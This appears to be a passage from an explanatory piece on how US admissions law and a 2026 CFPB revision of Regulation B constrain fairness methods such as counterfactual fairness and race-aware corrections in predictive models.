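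The method would be legally risky in US admissions, even if its purpose is to remove the influence of race. A court is likely to compare the two applicants with identical grades and see an adjustment based on race, although a defender could rightly reply that counterfactual fairness gives the same applicant the same prediction under either race. The ruling was about race, and other rules govern the use of sex.

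US credit rules present a similar obstacle. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long barred lenders from considering race or sex in credit decisions, with limited exceptions. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule, effective July 21, 2026, that changed other parts of the regulation. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the rule removed the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could count as discrimination because of its unequal results. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that, in the bureau's reading, discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic does not refer to an action's effects.

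This reading favors fairness through unawareness. A lender now faces less risk under this law if it leaves out race and relies on substitutes for it, but still risks breaking the law if it uses race to correct for those substitutes. Greenberg Traurig cautions that courts may not accept the bureau's interpretation.

The 2026 rule also prohibits or restricts special purpose credit programs that target customers by race, sex or religion, as Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* reports. These programs are an exception that lets lenders design loans for groups that have had trouble getting credit, so they might have offered a way around the problem. NCLC, a consumer law organization, says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that the rule practically eliminates such programs at for-profit lenders.

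Designers could use the protected attribute A only during training, by penalizing unfairness in a predictor that does not take A as an input. That would reduce the legal difficulty, though lawyers might still question the training. It would also limit the predictor, which can't undo A's effect on each person's features without A. The predictor could still use observed non-descendants of A, since this doesn't require anyone's race or sex, but there were none for the law school applicants.
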